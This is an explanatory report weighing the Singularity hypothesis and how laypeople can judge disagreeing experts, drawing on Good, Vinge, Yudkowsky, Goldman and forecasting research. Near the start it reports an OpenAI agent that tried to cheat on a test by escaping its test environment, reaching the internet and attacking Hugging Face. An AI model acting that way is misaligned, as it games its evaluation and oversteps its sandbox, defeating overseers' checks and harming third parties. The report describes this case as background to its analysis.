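# The Singularity hypothesis: how to judge a claim on which experts disagree

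## What does the Singularity hypothesis claim?

The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that AI that can improve AI will quickly become far more capable than humans and will change the world in ways we can't ordinarily predict. The statistician I. J. Good set out its core in 1965, and for most of the time since, it was an idea about the fairly distant future. In 2026, two of the best-known people in the AI industry said the Singularity had begun, and several scientists replied that it had not. People meant different things by the word, even when they were on the same side.

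In late July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent (a program that acts on its own to finish a task) had tried to cheat on a test by escaping the test environment, reaching the internet and attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about this and other advances.

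Altman's statements about when the Singularity happens appear to conflict, probably because he has meant different things by the word. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, he wrote: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he said humanity was inside the Singularity, but on a podcast released on December 6 he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). The blog post describes a gradual change, with scientific progress speeding up while people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes. In December he was talking about the moment when someone will "push the button on full RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI contributing to the research that produces better AI, and "full" seems to mean that it no longer needs people. A person can consistently hold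 that the gradual change has started and that nobody has pushed the button. Reporters have not always distinguished the two: ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) presented the July remark as a claim that AI can now improve itself, but Altman does not say this in any of the sentences it quotes.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, complained that none of these executives had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and found that AI met none of them. If the Singularity means losing control of technology, Marcus argues, people can still switch the machines off. If it means merging with AI through brain implants, or reaching a time when nobody can foresee what comes next, he thinks that has plainly not happened. If it means a machine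 far beyond any expert, Marcus lists ten tasks he had used in a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and counts at most two that current AI can do. One of the ten is making Nobel-calibre discoveries. His count may be out of date, because he was answering Altman's July remark, and on September 8 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

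Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes two other critics. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the Hugging Face attack on careless network security. He granted that the point at which AI improvements come mainly from AI coding and optimising itself "is certainly a thing slowly arriving", but he saw no Singularity in it, because people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said the Singularity has to "be good at everything and change everything", whereas current AI is strong at code and proofs but weak at common sense. Seth also warned against trusting the feeling of standing at a turning point, because from every position on an exponential curve the way ahead looks steep and the way behind looks flat. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but it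 leaves open whether AI is speeding up its own development, which could be measured.

### Where the idea came from

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He expected that after the first ultraintelligent machine, later ones "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". The first would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before 2000.

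The argument starts from a machine that is already far beyond every human. Most later versions start at about the human level, which brings the beginning closer but requires stronger feedback, since a machine no better than its designers has to get ahead of them. The argument also doesn't justify the word "unquestionably", because even if a machine could design a better one, it doesn't follow how much better the new machine would be, how soon it would arrive, or how many times the process would repeat. The philosophers David Chalmers and David Thorstad have since examined this step in detail. Good (1962) had himself noticed that the chain could break if a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" with a much better one.

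The name came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He first published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Vinge argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, nobody can see past that point in history, just as nobody can see into the middle of a black hole, and the world goes "far beyond our understanding" (quoted in Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all*). John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in the 1950s, in a conversation that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam paraphrased, but he was apparently talking about ordinary technology advancing ever faster.

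Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such experiments faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from animals, and would create even more intelligent minds in less time. He named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI itself, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He wrote that he would be surprised if it emerged before 2005 or after 2030.

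Vinge also described a world in which the Singularity never happens. Computer hardware would stop improving early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". The period would look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. Advocates of the Singularity hypothesis have seldom been so explicit about how it might fail.

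The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and something close to a merger of humans and computers around 2045. Kurzweil puts more emphasis than Good on long, smooth trends in technological progress, and he treats machines that design machines as a continuation of those trends.

### Three ideas under one name

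People were conflating these ideas by the time Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, separated them into three schools. Each has a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The school's strong claim is that progress follows curves regular enough to predict with fair precision when particular technologies, including AI, will arrive.

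The event horizon version of the hypothesis comes from Vinge. On this view, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and once something smarter takes over, the future will be fundamentally different from anything people have known. The strong form holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, just as a person would have to play chess as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. But a spectator who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win, so the example supports a weaker claim than absolute unpredictability.

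The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, describes a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that improves intelligence. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a chain reaction, until machines are orders of magnitude more powerful than human minds.

Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, but the three strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who extends today's curve of computer hardware to 2099 is predicting a world with smarter-than-human minds, and the strong event horizon claim rules out such predictions. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after those minds arrive, which the strong intelligence explosion claim denies. Evidence for one version may therefore count against another. The forum essay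 *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* accordingly judged each school separately, accepting accelerating change and the event horizon but calling the intelligence explosion "interestingly wrong".

The expert dispute is mostly about the intelligence explosion, so "Singularity hypothesis" here means that version. It proposes a mechanism, which evidence can support or undermine. From the event horizon version, this report keeps only the modest claim that the world would change too much for ordinary forecasting. The historical figures don't fit neatly into separate schools. Vinge called the "intellectual runaway", which is Good's idea, the essence of the Singularity. Good wrote that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way" (reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), a line Vinge might have written.

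### Five separate claims

Human-level AI can do about every intellectual task that a capable person can. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe the Singularity as the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process.

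People use "recursive self-improvement" in a wide and a narrow sense, and some disagreements arise only from this difference. In the wide sense, which this report uses, AI only has to contribute to research that produces more capable AI, with or without human help. This already happens. Klainerman, a mathematician sceptical of the whole scenario, mentions AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that help train its own underlying language model. In the narrow sense, the system must improve its own ability to improve, and keep doing so without human help. Zhang and colleagues found no deployed system that had convincingly done this.

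With the terms fixed, the hypothesis comes apart into five claims:

1. People build human-level AI.
2. AI then does most of the research that produces better AI.
3. This speeds up progress in AI.
4. The speed-up lasts until AI is far beyond humans.
5. The world changes radically as a result.

Claim 1 is about general ability, and it is the claim Marcus and Seth attack when they point to what current systems still do badly. Claim 2 does not strictly depend on it, because an AI could be excellent at programming and running experiments and still lack the common sense that Seth finds missing. Crowcroft holds a similar view, since he thinks AGI is "a long, long way off" but sees AI slowly taking over the work of improving AI.

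Klainerman objects to claim 2. Present systems optimise for goals that people give them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, and he asks what goal of that kind would have led anyone to calculus or quantum mechanics. He expects humans to remain responsible for AI improvements that need new ideas for the foreseeable future. He compares the problem to creating life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but nobody has got them to sustain one another. If he is right, a self-running loop is a long way off. But claim 2 covers only "most of the research", and most research doesn't need ideas as original as calculus. AI might do nine tenths of the work and speed it up considerably while people supply the rare new idea. In that case, the objection would weaken claim 4 more than claim 3.

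Claims 2 and 3 also don't have to be true together. Suppose that AI writes all the code at a laboratory, but each new idea still needs a test that occupies the laboratory's computers for a month. AI would then be doing most of the research, but progress would hardly be faster than before.

Claim 4 is the most important, and a person can accept the first three claims and still reject it. An engineer might expect human-level AI soon (claim 1), expect it to take over AI research (claim 2), and expect its first year of research to bring as much progress as three years of human research (claim 3). But the engineer might also think that good ideas get harder to find, so that each gain makes possible another only half as large. Total progress, measured in years at the old human pace, would then be 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which never exceeds 6. AI would quickly make about six years' worth of progress,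 and then the gains would run out. If the engineer doubts that this would take AI far beyond humans, they would reject claim 4. If each gain instead made possible another just as large, the total would grow without limit. This is the threshold in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, and growth models make it exact.

Some evidence suggests that the gains from self-improvement fade. Zhang and colleagues report that most systems that improve themselves without outside help level off quickly, and one well-known method, in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, levels off after a few rounds. These systems are small loops around a single model, so they show that gains can fade but give little evidence about whether they will fade across a company's whole research programme. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves only software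 from wider ones in which it also improves chip technology, and then chip production. Even if the software loop were too weak to run away by itself, a wider loop still could, though more slowly, because new factories take longer to build than new models take to train. Rejecting claim 4 for software therefore doesn't rule it out for the wider loops.

People also disagree about how fast the process must be to deserve its name. Vinge wondered about the world "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. In response to the forum essay's argument that energy limits would stretch the process over years, a commenter asked whether an explosion that took a week instead of a day was only an "intelligence gust of warm wind".

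Claim 5 concerns the world outside the laboratory. Superintelligence might exist for years while courts, hospitals and building sites continued to work at human speed. Radical change might also come without superintelligence, if roughly human-level AI became cheap enough to do most paid work.

The 2026 dispute seems to be about several different claims on this list. Altman wrote in his blog post that what claim 5 describes has begun, but in December he spoke of the self-running loop as still in the future. Marcus denies that claim 1 has come true but allows that superintelligence may arrive someday, "most likely not this decade", which is a disagreement about dates. Crowcroft accepts much of claim 2 but doesn't think it is new.

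Two people can also agree that each of the five claims is likely and still disagree about whether to expect the Singularity, because the hypothesis requires all five to be true. Someone who gives each claim a probability of 95 percent, assuming that the ones before it hold, gives the whole hypothesis about 77 percent. If the probability for each claim is 80 percent instead, the hypothesis gets about 33 percent.

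## Why is it so hard to tell which experts to trust about it?

An assessor, someone who has to judge the hypothesis without being an expert on all of its parts, needs a probability for each of the five claims. Hardly anyone knows enough about machine learning, chip production, the economics of research and the other relevant fields to work these out alone. Most of the probabilities have to come from other people, whose estimates differ so much that the same event can be likely according to one person and unlikely according to another.

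The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard statement of this problem in *Experts* (2001). A layperson has to decide which of two rival experts is more credible, without the time or ability to become an expert. The layperson has no opinions in the field, or none they trust, so they can't judge the experts' answers directly. A juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other has a similar problem, but can check whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman asks whether there are similar checks for experts.

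### Five sources of evidence

He lists five things a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records, meaning their past predictions whose outcomes are known.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a layperson, who usually can't check the premises or tell how strongly they support the conclusion. But a layperson can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one has a reply to every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the layperson judges the speakers before judging the subject. He admits that this is tricky, since a well-coached speaker can also reply quickly and smoothly.

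Agreement from other experts counts only to the extent that they reached their views with some independence. Goldman proves that a follower who would echo a leader just as readily when the leader is wrong adds no further evidence. He treats credentials as a kind of agreement too. A doctorate means that established people in a field judged that the candidate had mastered the methods and facts they accept. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that someone can build AI systems, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee how such systems will affect the world.

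Laypeople can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot, such as when researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money routinely oversell their evidence.

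Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of the five. To use one, a layperson has to be able to tell which of an expert's past answers were right. Goldman argues that this is sometimes possible, because a statement can change from esoteric, meaning that a layperson has no way to check it, to exoteric, meaning that a layperson can. For example, in 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. If someone keeps making predictions of this kind and they keep turning out right, a layperson can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the person has some knowledge or method that other people lack.

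A record of success is unlikely to be luck when each question has many possible answers. A doctor who cures a patient, for example, has picked one medicine out of tens of thousands. A few good records can also give us reason to trust other people, because proven experts train them and vouch for their colleagues. This gives credentials and agreement among experts some of their value, which they lose in a field where nobody has a track record.

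### Can laypeople use these tests?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) accepts that Goldman has found the right signs of a reliable expert, but argues that in any lasting dispute it takes expertise to read them. A trained advocate for an industry will outshine a real expert in debate, unless the expert is also a good debater. Scientists constantly depend on one another, and even a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, so a layperson would have to know how much deference is normal in the field to tell healthy agreement from herding. Each side can also usually point to something the other stands to gain.

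Levy thinks track records have the same problem when people dispute what counts as a success. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. He also mentions the 2008 recession, which some researchers have linked to many thousands of extra deaths, while others find that deaths tend to fall during recessions. Experts still disagree about this even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure.

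Levy concludes that people use these tests only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust their professors, but someone who starts by trusting bad sources will apply the same tests just as carefully and end up trusting more bad sources. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert passes judgement in someone else's field. Levy argues that a layperson who picks a winner between two experts is at least as unreliable.

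The head of an AI company gains when people expect great things from AI, and a well-known critic's reputation may depend on AI disappointing them. A layperson can see both interests but can't measure which one distorts judgment more. People also disagree about what would count as success. Altman and Marcus, for example, mean different things by "Singularity".

But Levy sets a high bar. He asks whether the tests can justify trust from the ground up, well enough to say that one layperson trusts experts more wisely than another. An assessor needs only evidence that shifts a probability somewhat. Levy grants that the tests filter out some unreliable testimony, and that a reminder to check someone's funding or credentials is sometimes useful. Other philosophers he discusses are more hopeful. Elizabeth Anderson, for example, holds that ordinary citizens can tell reliable experts from unreliable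 ones.

Levy concedes that anyone can read some track records, but he says that disputes with such records don't last, because people have already used the records to settle them. But this assumes that the outcomes are known, and the dispute about the Singularity has lasted partly because the decisive outcomes haven't happened yet. A layperson can ask each expert for a precise, dated prediction, write it down and check it later, and none of this takes expertise. This works for predictions as clear as that of the eclipse, though Levy is largely right about vaguer ones.

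### What forecasters need in order to become good

It is hard to tell which experts to trust about the Singularity because there have been no earlier Singularities to check their methods against. Distance in time alone can't explain the difficulty. The eclipse of 2130 is more than a century away, but few people would doubt an astronomer about it, because astronomers have used the same methods to predict many earlier eclipses, and anyone could go outside and check.

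Shanteau (1992) concluded in *Competence in experts* that how well experts judge depends largely on the task. He noticed that researchers who were unimpressed by experts had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had studied people who work on more stable things, such as physicists. In his review, he found real skill among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors did some of their tasks well and others badly.

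The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying the impressive intuitions of fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, spent much of his showing how intuition goes wrong. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that what the expert can see now reliably indicates what comes next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They added that confidence is a poor guide, since people without skill can feel just as sure.

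A weather forecaster meets both conditions, because they predict tomorrow's temperature and find out a day later whether they were right. Stewart and colleagues (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that human forecasts of temperature and rain were highly accurate, and better than those of a forecasting model then in use. Vinge's 1993 forecast ran to 2030, too late for him to learn within his working life whether that end date was right.

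A weather forecaster also gets to repeat the task thousands of times. Practice on one task doesn't carry over completely even to a similar one, and Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict hail less well than temperature and rain. The Singularity would happen only once, so people forecasting it can't practise in the same way.

Experts also do better when they agree on which evidence to use. Weather forecasters work from the same readings of pressure, wind and temperature, and Stewart and colleagues found that the forecasters' predictions agreed closely. People who forecast the Singularity don't agree on which evidence matters. Kurzweil relies on long trends in technology, Good reasoned from what a very intelligent machine could do, and Marcus looks at the tasks that current systems fail at.

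It also helps if experts can break a problem into parts and check each part separately. The Singularity hypothesis does somewhat better here because it already divides into five claims, some of which can be tested before others. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) applied a list of ten task properties, drawn from Shanteau and from Kahneman and Klein, to predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The only property that clearly favoured the forecasters was that everybody expects them to make some errors. Armstrong and Sotala recommend splitting up the problem, and say forecasters can also improve their odds by fitting a model to data or predicting what will happen in the years before human-level AI arrives.

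Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, but a person who works from an explicit model, as astronomers do when they calculate the date of an eclipse, doesn't need trained intuition. This makes a forecast more trustworthy only if people have tested the model on cases like the one in question. Some parts of a Singularity forecast have been tested quite well. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows at a steady exponential rate, held for decades, and Armstrong and Sotala call it a wildly successful prediction. But nobody has tested in the same way what happens when AI does most AI research.

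Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from "grind", or a lot of steady work, from progress that needs new insights. People predict grind fairly well. Video game companies, for instance, are usually too optimistic about release dates, but seldom ridiculously so. Insights are much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that had been open since 1859. In 2012, they thought its age suggested that a solution probably wasn't close, but that any estimate would need much wider margins of error than a forecast of grind. Klainerman objects that AI can't supply the new ideas its own improvement would need. If he is right, the date is also harder to predict.

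Knowing a great deal about AI may even make some forecasters too confident. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but very little on their long-term ones, and who become as confident about the long term as they are about the short term. If an AI researcher can tell which experiment will work next month, both the researcher and everyone listening can easily assume that this skill extends to predicting the next twenty years.

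### What old forecasts can teach

If nobody has a track record on the Singularity itself, an assessor might still ask how well people forecast distant events in general. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for studies that had scored large numbers of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, considered scoring some himself, and commissioned a new study. He mainly found it difficult to learn much of value from these efforts, and he gives seven reasons.

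Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters wrote that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else would count as one of these, or a machine that could beat people at chess. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to judge. But even precise forecasts can be hard to check. To check a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, someone has to decide what counts as a city and find figures for the right year.

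Most forecasters also left out how sure they were, which matters because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50 percent sure and a bad one for someone who claimed 90 percent. Their forecasts usually can't be compared with those of a simple method, such as extending a trend, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters were skilful or had chosen easy questions. They also had little incentive to be accurate, and in the best-known exercises nobody involved seems to have gone back to check the forecasts.

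Muehlhauser's last two reasons are why even a good set of scores might not teach us much: few studies were designed to show why some forecasts did better than others, and old exercises may differ too much from the forecasts people want to make now. A better experiment on ten-year forecasts would take at least ten years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did collect forecasts for up to 25 years ahead, the last of which come due by 2026.

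Muehlhauser says only that nobody has measured the accuracy of long-range forecasts well, not that the forecasts are bad. Kahneman and Klein go further and call the long-range forecasting of political events "simply impossible", pointing out how differently the twentieth century would have gone had Hitler, Stalin and Mao been born female. Muehlhauser suspects that some questions, such as whether a stable trend will continue, may be easier than political ones. AI forecasts probably involve both kinds of question, since progress in computing follows fairly smooth trends while a government's decision to halt a project does not.

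A forecaster can make a vague forecast easier to settle by naming people who will later judge it, then predicting what they will decide. The forecasting platform Metaculus used this method for a question about a supposed new source of nuclear energy. Two named people were to settle the question, and a panel of three physicists would decide if they disagreed. The same could be done for the Singularity, but the forecaster would then be predicting the judges' opinions as well as the future of AI.

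### Claims that waiting cannot refute

When an expert says that the Singularity will happen but gives no date, no amount of waiting can prove them wrong. Suppose two experts each give a 50 percent chance that human-level AI will ever arrive. If it does arrive, one expects it within 25 years and the other within 100, with every year in the period equally likely. After 20 years without it, the first expert should lower their estimate to about 17 percent, but the second only to about 44 percent. An expert who names no period can stay at 50 percent forever.

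The sceptic's claim has the opposite flaw, because a prediction that the Singularity will never happen could be proved wrong one day but can never be proved right. Sceptics can also build up an impressive record without knowing anything about AI. Someone who predicts every January that human-level AI will not arrive that year will be right every time until the year it arrives.

Even if we found out whether the Singularity happens, we would learn little about which experts were skilful. The question has only two possible answers, so everyone on one side will be right, including those who guessed. Goldman's doctor has to find one medicine among tens of thousands, so a string of cures is unlikely to be luck. A prediction that also specifies how and when the Singularity will happen is harder to get right by chance, so getting it right would be better evidence of skill.

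### Does the wait still last decades?

The argument so far is based on the assumption that the decisive outcomes are decades away. That was natural in 2001, when Goldman's paper came out, but it is less safe now. Armstrong and Sotala suggest extracting the part of any large claim that people could check. Some predictions can be checked as they stand, such as Kurzweil's that a computer will pass the Turing test (in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation) by 2029. In other cases, readers have to work out what the forecaster meant. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress.

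The table does the same for each of the five claims. Each time is a rough estimate, given that the earlier claims on the list come true.

| Claim | What would count as an outcome | When people could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People build human-level AI | One system does nearly everything on a list of varied intellectual tasks, fixed in advance, as well as a capable person | Possibly within a few years; Kurzweil's date is 2029 |
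| 2. AI does most AI research | A laboratory's progress would continue at much the same pace if most of its researchers left | Possibly 2027, on the AI Futures Project's forecast; outsiders might learn of it later |
| 3. This speeds up progress | Gains that used to take a year regularly take a few months | Within a year or two of the speed-up |
| 4. The speed-up lasts until AI is far beyond humans | AI beats the best experts by a wide margin at virtually all intellectual tasks | Success would be plain within months or years; failure perhaps only in hindsight |
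| 5. The world changes radically | Work, health and economic growth move far outside anything in past records | Years or decades later, and perhaps only in hindsight |

Claim 1 has a near date, but the Turing test is a poor measure of it because a machine could be good at conversation and still fail at many other intellectual tasks. The list of ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet is closer to what an assessor needs, but it would settle the matter only for people who had accepted it beforehand. If a system did all ten, other critics could reasonably add an eleventh.

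Claim 2 is hard to judge because only a few companies have the evidence, which is Muehlhauser's problem of the forecast that is precise but hard to check. The answer also depends on what people count. AI might write nearly all of a laboratory's code while people still make the few decisions on which everything else depends, which is why the table includes the question of what would happen if most of the researchers left. No company is likely to run that experiment, so outsiders will have to estimate the answer.

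Testing Claim 3 means comparing actual progress with how fast the field would have moved without help from AI, which nobody can observe. If progress doubles in speed in a year when laboratories also double their computing power, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI and how much from the added computing power. Still, people can estimate AI's contribution and improve their estimates each year, which is much better than waiting for 2045.

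Evidence on claim 4 could come sooner than one might expect. The engineer in the earlier example expected each round of gains to be half the size of the last, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion would say that each round brings at least as much progress as the one before. Even if they agree that the first round brings three years' worth of progress, the engineer expects a year and a half from the second and the other person expects at least three years. Two rounds could in principle show which of them is closer, but the measurements may be too rough, and a slow second round might only mean that the laboratory was waiting for new chips. Failure would therefore be hard to recognise, because after a year with little progress, believers could reasonably call it a pause and sceptics could reasonably call it the end.

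People could disagree about claim 5 even while living through what it describes, as Altman and his critics may already be doing. Economic statistics will help, but they arrive late, and it takes years of data to tell a lasting change from a boom.

An assessor may therefore soon have a few real outcomes to work with, instead of almost none. But a short record can mislead, as the philosopher Alice Huang shows with a computer model in *Track Records*. Her simulated scientists try to work out how biased a coin is. Each tosses it once per round, and all of them can see a perfect record of how well everyone has predicted the tosses so far. The group is less accurate when its members move their beliefs towards those of the scientists with the best records than when they ignore one another's opinions. Some scientists have good records early on through luck alone, the others copy them, and soon everyone's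 opinions are so similar that the records can no longer show who is better.

The model is very simple and concerns scientists who judge each other, so it can't show how large the effect would be among people who follow AI. But the danger is easy to imagine. Depending on whether AI replaces the best researchers in 2027, either the people who predicted it or their critics will become famous because of a single result. Huang's simulated scientists did much better when they waited for 50 tosses before they listened to anyone. She notes that getting a longer record of weather forecasts takes only a few more days, but that this isn't possible for many scientific questions.

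The early outcomes will also be more useful if the generation time, the time between one AI system and the better one it helps build, is long. If it is a year or two, results on the first three claims will come in well before anyone knows about claim 4, and people can use them to decide whose views on claim 4 to take seriously. If it shrinks to a few weeks, the evidence for claim 3 and the outcome of claim 4 might arrive in the same year, too late for a track record to help much.

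## Who counts as an expert, and what does their agreement show?

If the decisive results may come too late to build track records on, an assessor has to work mostly with what experts say now, and first has to decide who the experts are. No established field studies the question. Karnofsky made this point in *AI Timelines* in 2021, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had published several long reports on when AI might transform the world. He listed the questions behind those reports and the disciplines each one needs, and no job or degree covers all of those disciplines. For example, comparing AI models with brains takes AI and neuroscience, while judging whether the world economy could grow explosively takes growth economics and economic history.

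Karnofsky doubts that forecasting AI suits a university department. He thinks it is closer to predicting who will win an election than to political science, and closer to trading shares than to economics. He also objects to relying on AI researchers alone, which he compares to asking solar energy companies, or oil companies, to forecast climate change.

Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert knows unusually many of the true answers in a field and can work out new ones. In the weak sense, an expert only has to know the evidence and what leading people in the field think of it, and may be wrong about the answers. Many people are experts on the Singularity hypothesis in the weak sense, but nobody can yet show that they are an expert in the strong sense. Several groups do know a great deal about particular claims.

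| Group | What its members know well | Where this helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How AI systems learn and what they fail at | Claims 1 and 2 (human-level AI; AI does most AI research) |
| Staff of the leading AI laboratories | Unreleased systems, and how much of the laboratory's work AI already does | Claims 2 and 3 (AI does most AI research; progress speeds up) |
| Growth economists | How research effort turns into progress, and how new technology spreads | Claims 3, 4 and 5 (progress speeds up; the speed-up lasts; the world changes) |
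| Forecasters | How to turn mixed evidence into probabilities | All five, but only by drawing on other people's knowledge |
| Philosophers | What the claims mean, and whether the conclusions follow from the premises | The step from claim 3 to claim 4 |
| Safety researchers | How capable AI systems behave in tests, and how people might lose control of them | Claims 1 and 2, and the harmful side of claim 5 |

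Nobody on this list is well placed to judge claim 4, that the speed-up lasts until AI is far beyond humans. Economists have theories about whether research gets harder as it advances, but their data come from research done by people. Staff at AI labs can watch AI doing research, but most have no training in how whole fields progress. They also can't publish much of what they see, although Anthropic showed internal data to the evaluator METR in 2026.

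Forecasters have a different limitation. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, earned the title on questions about world politics. They have shown that they can weigh evidence on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but they may know little about AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this skill carries over to unusual ones.

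### What each group stands to gain

Excitement about AI helps AI companies attract investors, customers and staff. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2025 with 25 researchers, several of whom described pressures of this kind. A start-up founder said that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and so have to show investors that they are growing. The companies also benefit from playing down risks, because a frightened government might regulate them. Executives therefore have reason to describe AI as both powerful and safe.

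Alarm brings safety organisations donations, recruits and meetings with ministers. Established academics, on the other hand, can gain by dismissing such concerns. A professor told Field and colleagues that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and a doctoral student said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A laboratory researcher believed that they could even lose funding for raising the subject.

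Experts can be biased without lying. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly, and whose sincere opinions may drift towards what the defence needs. Someone who has spent ten years warning about superintelligence, or ten years explaining why AI doesn't really think, is in a similar position.

Statements that people make against their own interest deserve more weight, and a likelihood ratio shows how much more. This is the probability of hearing a statement if it is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if it is false. Suppose the head of a laboratory would have a 90 percent chance of announcing rapid progress if progress were rapid and a 75 percent chance if it were not. The ratio is 1.2, so the announcement should raise a 10 percent estimate of rapid progress to about 12 percent. Now suppose the same person would have a 20 percent chance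 of admitting to a stall if there were one and a 2 percent chance if there were not. The ratio is 10, so the admission should raise a 10 percent estimate of a stall to about 53 percent.

Real statements are harder to classify, because it isn't always clear whether they serve the speaker's interest. Klainerman cites two high estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. A warning like Williams's could lead to regulation of the speaker's employer, which makes it look like a statement against interest. But it also implies that the employer's technology is very powerful, which investors may like to hear. Both estimates also concern extinction, which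 AI could conceivably cause without an intelligence explosion.

The interviews contain clearer cases of experts disagreeing with a view common among their colleagues. One researcher at a leading laboratory criticised the "all or nothing view" of self-improving AI and expected change to be much more gradual. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. But Field and colleagues had promised all participants anonymity, so neither risked much by disagreeing.

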